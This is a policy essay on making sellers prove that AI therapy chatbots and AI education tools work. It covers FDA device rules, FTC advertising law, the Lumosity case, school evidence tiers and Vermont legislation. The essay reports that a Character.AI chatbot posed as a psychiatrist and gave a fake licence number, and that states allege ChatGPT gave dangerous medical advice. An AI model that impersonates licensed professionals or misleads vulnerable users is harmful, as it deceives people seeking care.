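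Abrams, of Public Citizen, raised a different problem at the meeting. He warned that once the FDA has authorised a chatbot, its maker may use the authorisation as a defence against people the chatbot has harmed. This could happen with premarket approval, which the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks many injury claims under state law. A company that proves its product's benefit could therefore make it harder for users to sue over harm.

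### Treatments that passed, and guidance that hasn't arrived

By the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty non-AI digital mental health devices for conditions including insomnia, depression, substance use disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Most need a prescription, and each is for a specific condition.

EndeavorRx, a video game for children with ADHD, shows how the system can work. The FDA authorised it in June 2020 through the De Novo route. Kollins and colleagues published the main trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* that year. In it, 348 children aged 8 to 12 played either EndeavorRx or a word game for about 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Scores on a computerised attention test rose by 0.93 points in the EndeavorRx group and 0.03 in the word-game group, an effect size of just under 0.3. Parents' ratings of ADHD symptoms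 improved about equally in both groups.

The FDA authorised the game to improve attention "as measured by computer-based testing", a narrow claim that the trial supports. A parent who wants a child to concentrate in class may reasonably ask for more, since the trial showed no advantage over a word game in the symptoms that parents see. But parents can at least learn from the claim what the evidence is about.

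EndeavorRx was also easier to test than a chatbot would be. It had one main purpose, its makers could measure the results on a computer, and another game served as a convincing sham treatment.

No chatbot has got this far. Some companies report finished or ongoing trials, and two advertise an FDA designation that allows faster review of narrow medical uses. GAO warns that this designation doesn't guarantee authorisation, and Woebot received it but was never authorised.

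The FDA does not generally publish the applications it turns down, so the absence of authorised chatbots does not prove that none can meet the standard. Several companies may have tried and failed, or nearly all of them may have chosen wellness claims and never applied.

Companies that do want to apply still lack written instructions. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agenda of its device centre, lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments among documents still in development. The guidance was not among those the centre planned to publish in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

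In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on all kinds of generative AI medical devices, which rates risk by how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. The law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), finds no sign that the FDA wants a separate standard of proof for these devices. It also notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires, and that formal policy could take months or years. Both points support the complaint by Woebot's founder about missing guidance.

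Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the paper has drawn hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports rating risk in this way but wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA is trying a related idea in a pilot called TEMPO.

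### Claiming less to avoid the burden

The main objection to the device model, raised by Data & Society, is that sellers can avoid having to provide proof by describing their products in softer terms. Zuckerman told the FDA's advisers that the line between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. A user in crisis faces the same risk however the company described the product. In the formula, H depends on how people use the product, which the label indicates only roughly.

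The model also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. Suppose one company has a chatbot that relieves anxiety disorders and another has one that does nothing. Both can immediately advertise help with everyday stress. To claim that its chatbot relieves anxiety disorders, the first company must pay for a trial and wait for the FDA's decision. Users can't tell the two products apart, and the second company has no reason to find out whether its chatbot works.

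Thomas Hull, a psychologist who spoke for Slingshot AI, defended existing FDA policy. He told the committee that wellness chatbots can stay low risk under it, and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose and must be used alongside professional care. But disclaimers may have little effect. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association pointed out that people often ignore frequent alerts, and Zuckerman doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed a warning to seek it.

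Judging ChatGPT by how people use it would be difficult, because they use it to write code and plan dinners as well as for mental health support. A rule that required proof for every use would be impossible to follow, and even one limited to mental health would be awkward. OpenAI would have to seek authorisation for a product that it changes often, or stop ChatGPT from responding to anyone who mentions feeling low, including people with nobody else to ask. Palmer and Schwan argue that determined people will get hold of these tools whatever regulators do, so any workable policy has to start from the fact that many already use them to treat themselves.

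Regulators could also accidentally make general-purpose chatbots more dangerous. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design. If it treated training a chatbot to handle conversations about suicide carefully as a sign that the company meant it for therapy, companies would have a reason to skip that training. The FDA already limits some inferences about intended use. Since 2021 it has not treated a new use of an authorised device as intended merely because the maker knows that health professionals use it that way. That rule doesn't cover ChatGPT, but it suggests that OpenAI's knowledge of how people use the chatbot would not be enough by itself to establish an intended use.

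These replies work well for general-purpose chatbots but much less well for purpose-built ones. Slingshot built Ash for psychological support, so it can't argue that Ash has many other uses. Without a new law, the FDA could consider both Ash's design and the therapy claim that Slingshot quoted from an adviser when it decides what Ash is for. For products like this, much of the gap comes from how the FDA has chosen to use its powers.

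Palmer and Schwan propose a compromise that would let makers of non-prescription tools volunteer for certification of safety and efficacy. A company would bear the burden of proof only if it wanted the certificate, and tools without one could still be sold freely. This would help the honest company in the example if users, employers or app stores looked for certificates. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association suggested a similar measure to the FDA's advisers, a public list of the tools the agency has cleared.

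### The same software in Europe

The European Union also relies on the maker's intended purpose. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 excludes software for general purposes and for well-being, so the companion and the stress chatbot would usually not count as devices there either. A chatbot that treats an anxiety disorder would be a device, and its maker would need a clinical evaluation even in the lowest risk class. If the software supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it falls into class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. A chatbot that assessed users and chose their treatment would probably meet that description. The maker of one that only delivered set exercises might argue for class I, which would let the maker certify the product without an independent body.

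The UK's device regulations date from 2002, follow older EU law, and put much software in the lowest class, where makers declare their own compliance. The government has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health, the UK regulator considers what software does as well as its stated purpose, so an app that only displays fixed advice may not be a device even if it mentions a disorder. A sophisticated chatbot easily meets the functional test, but it is a device only if it also has a medical purpose, and British makers can avoid claiming one just as American makers can.

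## The case for requiring proof only of what sellers advertise

Advertising law lets anyone sell a chatbot, but a company that makes a factual claim about its chatbot must already have evidence for it. A company could say only that its chatbot talks with people about their day. If it wants to add that users feel less anxious, it needs evidence first. Supporters of this approach would let buyers decide what is worth having, as long as sellers don't mislead them.

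The rule also covers wellness claims that device law leaves alone, such as help with everyday stress.

### The reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the US, established the rule in 1972 in a case about Pfizer's advertising claim that a sunburn treatment would anaesthetise nerves in sunburned skin. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC decided that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for such a claim before making it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, pointed out that a company without that basis breaks the law even if its claim is true.

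In a later policy statement, the FTC (1984) listed six factors that determine how much evidence is enough: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) describes this as essentially a cost-benefit analysis. The third and fourth factors resemble H and B in the earlier formula, so a company needs better evidence for a claim that could do more damage. The formula did not include the cost of evidence, but the FTC can consider it. If a trial would cost ten times what a simple stress app earns in a year, the FTC can accept less evidence.

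The FTC is stricter when an advertisement mentions evidence. A company that says "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the evidence it advertises.

For health claims, the FTC generally expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Whether this always requires a randomised trial is disputed. The law firm Keller and Heckman objects in *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* that FTC guidance from 2022 purports to require randomised trials for every health claim, from "support heart health" to "treat chronic heart failure". The firm adds that the FTC had not yet based any enforcement action on the guidance. If the FTC did enforce it, the maker of a stress chatbot would need a randomised trial to satisfy the FTC, even though the FDA would require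 no evidence.

### Who has to prove what in court

The seller must have the evidence, but in court the FTC must prove that the seller didn't have enough. This is much easier than proving that a product is useless. The FTC can demand the company's evidence and ask experts whether it supports the claim. If a company advertised relief from anxiety based on an uncontrolled study like Slingshot's, an expert could explain that the users might have improved anyway.

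Private plaintiffs in California have a harder task. The National Council Against Health Fraud, a campaign group, sued a seller of homeopathic remedies over its claims that 50 products relieved conditions ranging from colds to learning disorders. The group presented expert testimony that homeopathy in general does not work, but it had not tested any of the 50 products. It argued that the seller should have to prove they worked. Justice Grignon (2003), writing for a California appeal court in *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, rejected that argument.

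California's legislature had let prosecutors, but not private citizens, demand evidence from advertisers, and Grignon reasoned that this limit protects advertisers from harassment. Even prosecutors must prove that a claim is false or misleading if they sue. The court also thought the group could have proved its case, because anyone could buy the remedies and test them. Federal courts in California were still citing the decision in 2025, according to Syfert's *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, a web page that tracks later citations.

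Anyone can try most chatbots too, but testing whether one helps people is expensive, because a trial that could rule out even a small benefit needs hundreds of participants. Plaintiffs can also rely on published research or anecdotes, but there may be no research on a new chatbot, and anecdotes are weak evidence about an average benefit.

European law can shift the burden further. Article 12 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) requires member states to let courts or authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claim when this seems appropriate in the circumstances. If the trader supplies no evidence, or too little, the court or authority can treat the claim as inaccurate. Under such a rule, a court could have asked the homeopathy company for its evidence and ruled against it if none came. But the trader bears this burden only if the court or authority decides to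 ask for evidence.

### What Lumosity claimed

In January 2016 the company behind Lumosity, a set of more than 40 "brain training" games, settled an FTC case over its advertising. Lumosity had been on sale since 2007, for $14.95 a month or $299.95 for life. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) alleges that the company claimed without adequate evidence that the games improved performance at school, at work, in sport and in everyday tasks, that they delayed memory loss and protected against dementia, and that they reduced the mental effects of conditions such as stroke and ADHD.

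The company had studies, and its website presented one, of 1,392 students at 43 schools, as research on academic performance. But the results it reported came from cognitive tests, on which students who used Lumosity improved more than those who had only ordinary lessons. A student who practises memory games may do better on a memory test without learning any more history or maths.

The evidence on ageing matched the claims less closely. In a study of people with mild cognitive impairment, the 16 who trained with Lumosity improved on a test of visual attention. A company blog post also cited research that followed almost 1,000 people for nine years and found that mentally stimulating experiences, such as education, appeared to offer some protection against decline. The post advised readers to exercise their brains, although the research was about education and similar experiences.

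The FTC separately charged that the company had falsely said scientific studies proved these benefits. To win on that charge, the FTC would have needed to show only that the studies did not prove what the company said they did, not that the games were useless. It also objected to the testimonials. The company had obtained 46 of the 160 on its website and in other marketing through contests with prizes such as an iPad or a trip to San Francisco, without properly telling readers.

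The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) bars the company from claiming that its games improve performance at school or work, delay memory loss or reduce its effects, unless it has randomised, adequately controlled trials of the product. The trials must be blinded as far as practicable. For other benefits, such as help with everyday tasks, the order accepts a wider range of scientific evidence. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on whether its evidence was good enough.

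The order imposed a $50 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all but $2 million because of the company's finances, according to the agency's press release. The company also had to tell subscribers on automatic renewal about the case and give them an easy way to cancel. At $79.95 a year, $2 million equals about 25,000 annual subscriptions. The company had advertised more than 35 million users, though many of them may have played for free.

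Lumosity stayed on sale. Its new chief executive told Fortune (2016) that the FTC "never had issues with the quality of the product", only with the advertising language. He had an interest in saying so, but this is how the rule is supposed to work. People who enjoyed the games could keep playing, and the company could repeat its old claims if it ran trials that supported them.

### AI products in 2025 and 2026

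The FTC has applied the same law to AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. They were against Workado, which had exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text; Air AI, which sold business opportunities; and Growth Cave, over claims about its "AI software". None of the three tested a claim that AI relieves distress or helps students learn.

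In June 2025 a coalition of consumer groups asked the FTC and the attorneys general and licensing boards of all 50 states to investigate Character.AI and Meta over chatbot characters that posed as mental health professionals, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies*.

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI the following May. PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026) reports that one of the company's chatbots had impersonated a psychiatrist and given a fake state licence number. The case fits a pattern described in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), in which states use long-standing consumer law against AI products marketed as substitutes for licensed professionals. By October the company was bankrupt, and 40 attorneys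 general were asking for its users to be protected in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

That same month, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that OpenAI deceived people about the chatbot's safety, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

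These state cases are about false credentials and safety, which are easier to litigate than benefit. Pennsylvania doesn't need a clinical trial to show that a chatbot has no medical licence. To challenge a claim that a chatbot relieves depression, a state would have to argue about what to compare the chatbot with and how large its effect is.

Claims about learning raise the same difficulty. In The Hechinger Report, an education news site, Natalia Kucirkova and Michael Levine complain that companies call school products "evidence-based" while relying on weak studies that no independent expert has reviewed. They want states and school districts to penalise false claims.

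### What "clinical-grade" promises

Only objective claims need evidence, and Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) explains that these are generally claims about something measurable or verifiable. "Reduces anxiety in four weeks" is easy to check, "a friendly companion" is too vague, and "clinical-grade" falls somewhere in between. Lyra Health has used such language, and Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026), a consumer health newsletter article, reports that other chatbots have offered "clinical-grade mental health support" or a "free personal AI therapist".

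A company could say that "clinical-grade" means only that clinicians helped to design the chatbot. A customer might reasonably think it means that researchers have tested the chatbot on patients and found that it works. The FTC's policy covers implied claims, so the company needs evidence for any reasonable interpretation of its words, including ones it did not intend. But the FTC would have to establish what the phrase means to customers, which it can do with consumer surveys, before it could argue about the evidence.

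Lyra took a bigger legal risk when it promised that every update would be "safe and proven". "Proven" refers to evidence much as "tests prove" does, so the FTC could expect Lyra to have proof. Lyra may well have unpublished evidence, which would suffice if it is good enough.

The FTC has recently proposed reading a great deal into vague marketing. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), a Techdirt opinion piece by Keith Fentonmiller, describes a draft policy from July. The FTC reasons in the draft that consumers expect the most accurate answers possible because companies market their chatbots as helpful, so a developer that quietly steers answers towards other goals is probably deceiving them. If "helpful" implies that much, "clinical-grade" could easily imply a clinical trial. Fentonmiller argues that the draft violates free speech and doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. But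 he objects to government control over what chatbots say, and he approves of the Workado case, in which the FTC challenged what a company said about its product.

### Cheap to run, but slow to act

Supporters can fairly say that this rule costs little to administer, because the FTC can choose the claims that look most doubtful or dangerous instead of reviewing every app before sale. The same rule covers sunburn treatments, brain games, tutors and therapy chatbots, so lawmakers don't have to define which conversations count as treatment. Honest companies can also sell a new product with modest claims and make stronger ones once they have the evidence.

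The main weakness is that enforcement comes after people have bought the product. One Lumosity post in the FTC's complaint dates from September 2009, more than six years before the settlement. With a similar delay, someone who relied on an unsupported claim about a depression chatbot might go without proper treatment for years, and a refund would not make up for that.

Penalties also have to be large to deter companies that expect not to be caught. If an unsupported claim earns a company $10 million and there is a one in five chance that a regulator will act, the company can expect to profit on average unless the penalty is at least $50 million. Companies may also pay far less than the official penalty. Air AI's settlement included an $18 million judgment, but its operators will pay $50,000 because they can't afford the rest, according to CFO Dive. States have obtained much more from richer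 companies. Levy notes that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, although that case was not about unproven benefits.

The FTC's policy on late evidence gives companies another reason to advertise before they have proof. A company that does so has broken the law, but the FTC says that suing is often inappropriate if later evidence proves the claim true. This is sensible when the FTC has few staff and many false claims to pursue, but a company confident in its claim may see little point in waiting for its trial to finish.

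Legislators could fix some of these problems without changing the basic rule. They could raise penalties, or give American courts a power like the one in Article 12. Neither change would affect a company that makes no claims about mental health.

The rule also doesn't generally require companies to publish their evidence. The FTC asks for the evidence privately and rarely announces an investigation before finishing it, so a user who reads that a chatbot is "proven" usually can't tell whether the company has a large randomised trial or a small pilot study. A school district has more leverage because it can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the evidence.

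## The case for making schools demand proof before they buy

No American regulator has to approve teaching software before schools use it. The FDA reviews products that treat disease, and the FTC can act against a false claim only after a company has made it, so an AI tutor can reach a classroom before anyone outside the company has tested it. Schools usually have to pay for the software, however, and supporters of this position want them to withhold the money until the seller shows that students learn more with the product than without it. The seller would then bear the burden of proof without a law requiring it. Families could still buy products that had not met this standard.

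Schools have plenty of money to bargain with. ExcelinEd's *Making Informed Decisions* cites an estimate that Americans spend more than $25 billion a year on education technology. Schools also have a better reason than most buyers to ask for evidence, because students can't delete an app a teacher has assigned. Much of the damage from a useless tutor, H in the earlier formula, is lost time. Two hours a week with it adds up to 72 hours over a 36-week school year, which a teacher could have used for lessons that work.

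### The four evidence tiers

In the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, the main federal law on school funding, Congress gave schools a four-tier scale for judging evidence. A product or teaching method must fit one of the tiers to count as "evidence-based". The U.S. Code still had the same definition in June 2026.

The top tier requires at least one well-designed experiment, usually a randomised trial, that found a statistically significant benefit. The second tier accepts a quasi-experiment, in which researchers compare the product's users with a similar group instead of assigning students by chance. The third accepts a correlation, such as a finding that students who use a maths app more get better marks, after adjusting for their marks the year before.

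The fourth tier requires no results from the product. According to EdSurge, an education news site, a company needs only a logic model, an account of how the product is supposed to lead to better results, and a plan to study whether it does. The maker of an AI tutor could cite research showing that quick feedback helps students, point out that its tutor gives quick feedback, and schedule a study for next year. Even if the research is sound, the tutor could be useless, for instance because its feedback is often wrong. In The Hechinger Report, Kucirkova and Levine call this tier too permissive because nobody checks the quality of the logic.

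EdSurge also reported in 2023 that LearnPlatform, a company that helps districts manage their software, had searched for evidence on the 100 products American schools used most in the first half of the 2022–23 school year. The company found published research that qualified for any of the tiers for only 26 of them. The table shows its counts alongside the probable status of the same evidence under drug law.

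| Tier | Evidence required | Under drug law | Products out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strong | One good experiment | Could serve as the main trial, but the company would need confirmatory evidence or a second trial | 5 |
| 2, moderate | One good quasi-experiment | Usually supporting evidence at most, because the groups may differ in ways nobody measured | 0 |
| 3, promising | One good correlational study with statistical controls | Not enough, though it may suggest what to test | 4 |
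| 4, rationale | A logic model and an effort to study the effects | At best a reason to begin trials | 17 |
| None | Nothing that fits a tier | Nothing | 74 |

Even the top tier is more lenient than drug law, because one successful study is enough no matter how many others failed, while the FDA considers all the relevant trials.

For competitive federal grants, the U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) also requires at least 350 students at more than one site for the top two tiers, and no overriding evidence of harm. A trial that finds no effect either way doesn't count against the product. If researchers assign 350 students individually, they have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.3, so a trial of the minimum size could easily miss a smaller benefit.

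There are reasons to be more lenient with schools than with drug companies. Teachers try new worksheets and textbooks all the time without a trial, and a poor maths app isn't physically dangerous. If schools had insisted on the top tier in 2022, they would have lost 95 of their 100 most used products, including some that probably worked. But the fourth tier is so easy to reach that a school learns very little from it. An executive whose company had reached all four tiers told EdSurge that everybody should have the fourth.

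### Where the tiers apply

The tiers also restrict very little of what schools spend. Pasachoff (2017), in *Two Cheers for Evidence*, found only two places where the law requires evidence. Schools with very poor results, or with groups of students who consistently fall behind, need improvement plans that include methods from the top three tiers. Districts must also use evidence in their plans for involving parents, but fourth-tier evidence is enough. Elsewhere the law mostly encourages evidence, or calls for it only if the state decides that it is "reasonably available".

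Even the money for struggling schools comes with a loose condition. Schools must use at least one method from the top three tiers, according to a summary by the American Institutes for Research. A school could apparently meet this condition with a well-tested reading programme and also buy an untested chatbot. The federal rule also doesn't cover state and local taxes, which pay for most American schooling.

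### Who checks a company's evidence

Since 2002, districts have been able to look up studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal database. The Clearinghouse collects and screens research on educational products and methods, according to the Kentucky Department of Education, so districts don't have to check for themselves whether a trial lost too many students or compared groups that differed from the start.

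In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many federal education research contracts, including work for the Clearinghouse, and the next month it laid off most of the staff of the institute that runs it. The existing reviews stayed online, but they are little help in judging AI products that came out later. The cuts also affect the tiers, because under the 2023 guidance a study can reach the top two for a competitive grant only if the Clearinghouse has reviewed it or the department has assessed it by the Clearinghouse's standards. Both now have far fewer people to do this.

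Private organisations offer certificates, but many of these certify something other than benefit. Digital Promise, an American nonprofit, awards one for "research-based design" to products whose makers drew on research about learning, a standard close to the fourth tier. Other certificates cover privacy, accessibility or ease of use. Kucirkova and Levine counted seven certification providers on one public index and warned that one body may call a product "usable" while another finds it "pedagogically unsound". Both could be right, since students can find a product easy to use and learn nothing from it. An administrator who sees only the badge may not know what it certifies.

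That leaves the districts' own staff to check the products. Coffey (2026), in *Screen Time Concerns Lead to Backlash Against Edtech Vetting Process*, reports that school boards, administrators and IT staff choose most products, often relying on the seller's data. Kim Whitman, who campaigns against smartphones in childhood, told Coffey's publication that no district's IT director could vet the products, and that leaving it to the companies would be like letting nicotine companies vet their own cigarettes.

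### AllHere in Los Angeles

In 2023 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the country, hired a small company, AllHere, to build an AI chatbot for students and their families. The contract was worth up to $6 million. AllHere's earlier product, automated messages to families about attendance, was much simpler. The district introduced the chatbot, Ed, in March 2024 as a personal assistant for each student. Three months later AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had paid about $3 million, switched Ed off. That November, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors.

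Kucirkova and Levine blame the affair on the lack of any system for assessing educational technology, but this is only partly convincing. AllHere ran out of money before anyone could find out whether Ed helped students, so a better way of grading studies would not have exposed the problem. Los Angeles was also one of the more demanding buyers. EdSurge reported in the year of the contract that the district had asked all its suppliers for evidence.

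The district bought a product that did not exist yet. AllHere could not have had a trial of Ed when it signed the contract, and evidence about its attendance messages would have been little help in judging a chatbot with a much larger job. A district in this position can still protect itself by asking for a working version in a few schools before it commits to the rest, checking the company's accounts, or tying payment to results. But a product commissioned from scratch cannot meet a rule that only requires an existing study, so a district with that rule would have to stop commissioning new products or exempt them and rely on promises.

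### Vermont's attempt to check once for every school

As introduced, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to educational technology products* (2026), known as H.650, would have moved the decision from districts to the state. Starting in July 2027, it would have barred schools from using any student software without a state certificate. The Secretary of State, whose office registers businesses, would have written the standards. One factor to consider was the "advantages of using the product compared with nondigital methods".

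This is an unusually good comparison, because a school needs to know whether an app works better than a workbook or a teacher with a small group. But the bill required the Secretary only to consider those advantages when writing the standards. The conditions that every certified product had to meet were about privacy and clear information, so the state could have certified a product that taught students nothing.

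The Vermont House removed the ban on uncertified products before passing the bill in March. Under the House version, companies would register and attest that they followed privacy law, and the state's Agency of Education would report by November 2027 on how certification might work. DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, a law firm's summary of the session, says that the Senate removed the certification requirement, but the House text shows that it had already been removed.

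In May a draft from the Vermont Senate Committee on Education (2026) kept the registry and added a pause on chatbots in teaching until 30 June 2028. A school principal could exempt any chatbot that was "educationally warranted". The draft would have changed the default from allowing chatbots to barring them, but it set no standard of proof for exemptions, so a principal could have demanded a randomised trial or accepted a sales presentation.

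The Vermont General Assembly (2026) also dropped the pause. It put only the registry into H.211, a law about companies that trade in personal data, which the governor signed on 16 June. From January 2027, companies must list their products and the schools that pay for them, link to their privacy policies, and attest that they comply with privacy law. They don't have to supply any evidence that students learn.

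Two other states considered vetting school software in the same session, and they did not require proof of benefit either. Utah ordered a study of software in its schools, according to Coffey, and the bill Rhode Island's House passed in April was about cameras, microphones and location tracking.

### The argument over certification

Boninger (2026), a researcher who studies marketing in schools, made the best case for Vermont's original bill in *Faith Boninger Testimony re H.650*. She told legislators that districts lack the staff, expertise and bargaining power to question sellers properly. She cited a company's figure that the average district it works with used 2,739 digital tools in a year. Teachers and administrators often adopt a product by clicking "accept" on terms that nobody negotiated. They also can't inspect the software that determines what a student sees next, because it belongs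 to the company. State certification would spare small districts from having to check products themselves and would back demands for information with the bargaining power of the whole state.

The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies that sell to schools, opposed the bill. Its director of state policy, Wilson (2026), testified in March that certification was a "pre-market approval" system and that local teachers know better than the Secretary of State what works in their classrooms. She doubted that a small office could evaluate thousands of products that change quickly, and warned that the bill's definition was broad enough to ban cloud storage. In April, SIIA (2026) added in a second testimony that the costs could drive smaller companies out of Vermont and leave schools with fewer and more expensive products.

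The objection about the definition is fair. Makers of word processors don't claim to teach anything, so it would be silly to ask them for a trial showing that students learn more with one. Legislators could have answered that objection by certifying only products whose makers claim a learning benefit.

SIIA's claim that certification would duplicate existing law is much weaker. SIIA told the senators that products bought with federal money must already meet the evidence tiers, but Pasachoff's reading of the law shows that this is true of only a small part of that money. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the warning about costs, since companies that already had the evidence could send Vermont a copy at little cost. SIIA cited research in which some kinds of software doubled students' usual progress, but a good result for one algebra programme is no evidence for the thousands of other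 products on sale and, if anything, is a reason to find out which of them work as well.

The Vermont Agency of Education raised a more serious problem in its *H.650 Testimony* (2026). It argued that nobody can judge a tool's effectiveness in the abstract, because that depends on how teachers use the tool, and that a certificate would give false assurance. An AI tutor that helps when a teacher checks the students' work might do nothing for students left alone with it.

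But this is also true of drugs, which work less well in patients who skip doses. A trial across many ordinary classrooms measures the average effect across good and bad teaching, and the certificate could describe how teachers used the product, just as a drug's label lists the dose. The agency's argument is strong against approval without such details, but much weaker when the evidence includes who used the product, for how long and with what help.

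### What the psychologists asked for

In September 2026 the American Psychological Association published a report on learning technology for children aged 5 to 18. In it, the Association calls for better evidence and rejects bans and fixed limits on screen time. "If you're going to claim learning, you should prove it," says Nicole Barnes, the Association's lead psychologist for education, in Chalkbeat's *American Psychological Association calls for higher ed tech standards, not screen bans* (2026).

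According to the Association's press release, reposted on therapytoronto.ca as *With education technology, engagement is not the same as learning*, the report puts the main responsibility on the companies and on the institutions that adopt their products. Companies should be ready to show that students learn, and schools should expect credible, independent evidence before they spend money. Chalkbeat adds that schools should not settle for studies commissioned by sellers, and should ask which students benefit as well as what happens on average. An average can hide losses for some students. If a tutor raises the scores of the stronger half of a class by 6 points and lowers the other half's by 2, the average still rises by 2.

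The report's most useful point for AI is about what to measure: "The real test of learning happens after the app is closed" (quoted in Langreo, 2026, *Students' Tech Engagement Doesn't Equal Learning, Psychologists Warn*). A student who uses a chatbot may hand in a better essay without becoming a better writer. Barnes suggests closing the app and asking the student to explain the idea or solve a new problem.

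The federal tiers contain no such rule. A study can qualify with a significant effect on any "relevant outcome", which for grants means whatever the product is designed to improve. A company whose chatbot is meant to improve essays could therefore run a proper randomised trial, let the students keep the chatbot while they write, and report a large benefit, even though the trial would not measure learning. A school considering an AI product may learn more by asking how the researchers tested the students than by asking which tier the study reached.

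During the pandemic, Barnes found her son playing a game that turned out to be his homework. She thought he was learning little from it and raised this with the principal, but the school kept the app. Because one parent has almost no power over what a school buys, she wants school systems and governments to hold companies to a higher standard.

### Standards in England

England has moved faster on safety than on proof of benefit. In January 2025 the Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in schools, in areas such as filtering harmful content, monitoring, security and privacy. A revision a year later added expectations about students' cognitive and emotional development, including the risk that students rely on the software instead of thinking for themselves. Schools can use the document as a checklist when they buy, but a company can meet the expectations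 without showing that its product helps students learn more.

The department has also paid for a pilot called the EdTech Evidence Board, run by the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body, to work out how to judge companies' evidence. Since 2011 the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity set up with government money, has funded independent trials in English schools and published the results, including the disappointing ones. This deals with two of the problems that American districts face, because the seller doesn't choose which results to publish and one trial can inform every school in the country. But the foundation can test only a small share of what is on sale, and schools are free to buy the rest.

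### Many small buyers and products that change

The United States has about 13,000 school districts, and most are too small to make a company do anything expensive. Suppose a trial costs $300,000 and a typical district brings in $15,000 a year in profit. If one district insists on a trial, the company is better off losing the contract. Twenty districts would have to refuse to buy at the same time before the company's lost profit for the year equaled the cost of the trial. Each district would also prefer that the others refuse, because it could keep using the product and still read the results later.

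Small districts can't easily produce the evidence themselves. If a district tests an AI tutor on 50 students and compares them with 50 others, it has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.56 standard deviations or larger. A tutor with half that effect could still be well worth buying, but the pilot would probably miss it.

Districts could solve both problems by acting together, as Vermont's already do on privacy. The Agency of Education reports 2,438 agreements between districts and companies, covering 923 products, under a standard contract that alliances in 28 states helped develop. About 40 of the state's districts and supervisory unions share legal and administrative help for a dollar per student, up to $5,000 each. Evidence of benefit is harder to share than a contract, because an AI tutor may work better in one school than another. But reading a study properly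 takes the same effort however many districts use the answer, so a joint buying group could do it once and refuse weak evidence on behalf of all its members.

Joint buying doesn't settle what happens when the product changes. Boninger points out that when a company updates its software, schools must accept the new version or pay to replace it, and that many updates now add AI. A district may buy a reading programme because it did well in a trial, then find that a chatbot has replaced the part where students wrote their own answers. The trial would still appear on the company's website, but it would no longer describe what the students are doing. Vermont's original bill would have made companies register every year, but it did not say whether a certificate lapsed after a major update.

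A contract could require the company to announce such changes and leave new features off until the district agrees to them. Large districts might get those terms, but small ones probably would not, since Boninger says that Google dictates its terms to districts.

The power to refuse payment also doesn't apply to free products. A teacher can start using a free AI tutor today, and students can use ChatGPT at home without asking anyone. A district can forbid the use of a tool it never bought, as New York City and Los Angeles have done with some uses of AI, but then it is acting as a regulator rather than a customer.

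## The case for barring some uses until their worth is shown

Several American states and cities have barred certain uses of AI outright. Supporters argue that children and people in distress can't easily judge whether a product is helping them, and have the most to lose if it isn't. They want products barred for these users until someone shows that the product helps or a licensed person takes responsibility for the result.

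Licensing the people who provide a service is a substitute for proving that the service works. A therapist, unlike a chatbot, can lose their licence and livelihood for giving dangerous advice. But a licence shows only that a therapist has the required training, and is weak evidence that their patients get better.

Drug regulation also bars products by default, but a company that runs good enough trials can expect the FDA to approve its drug. Most bars on AI uses have no equivalent process. In Illinois, for example, it would still be illegal to sell therapy by an unsupervised chatbot after ten successful trials.

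### Four state laws

Illinois and Nevada passed the first bans in 2025, and Vermont followed in June 2026. Utah regulates the same products without banning them.

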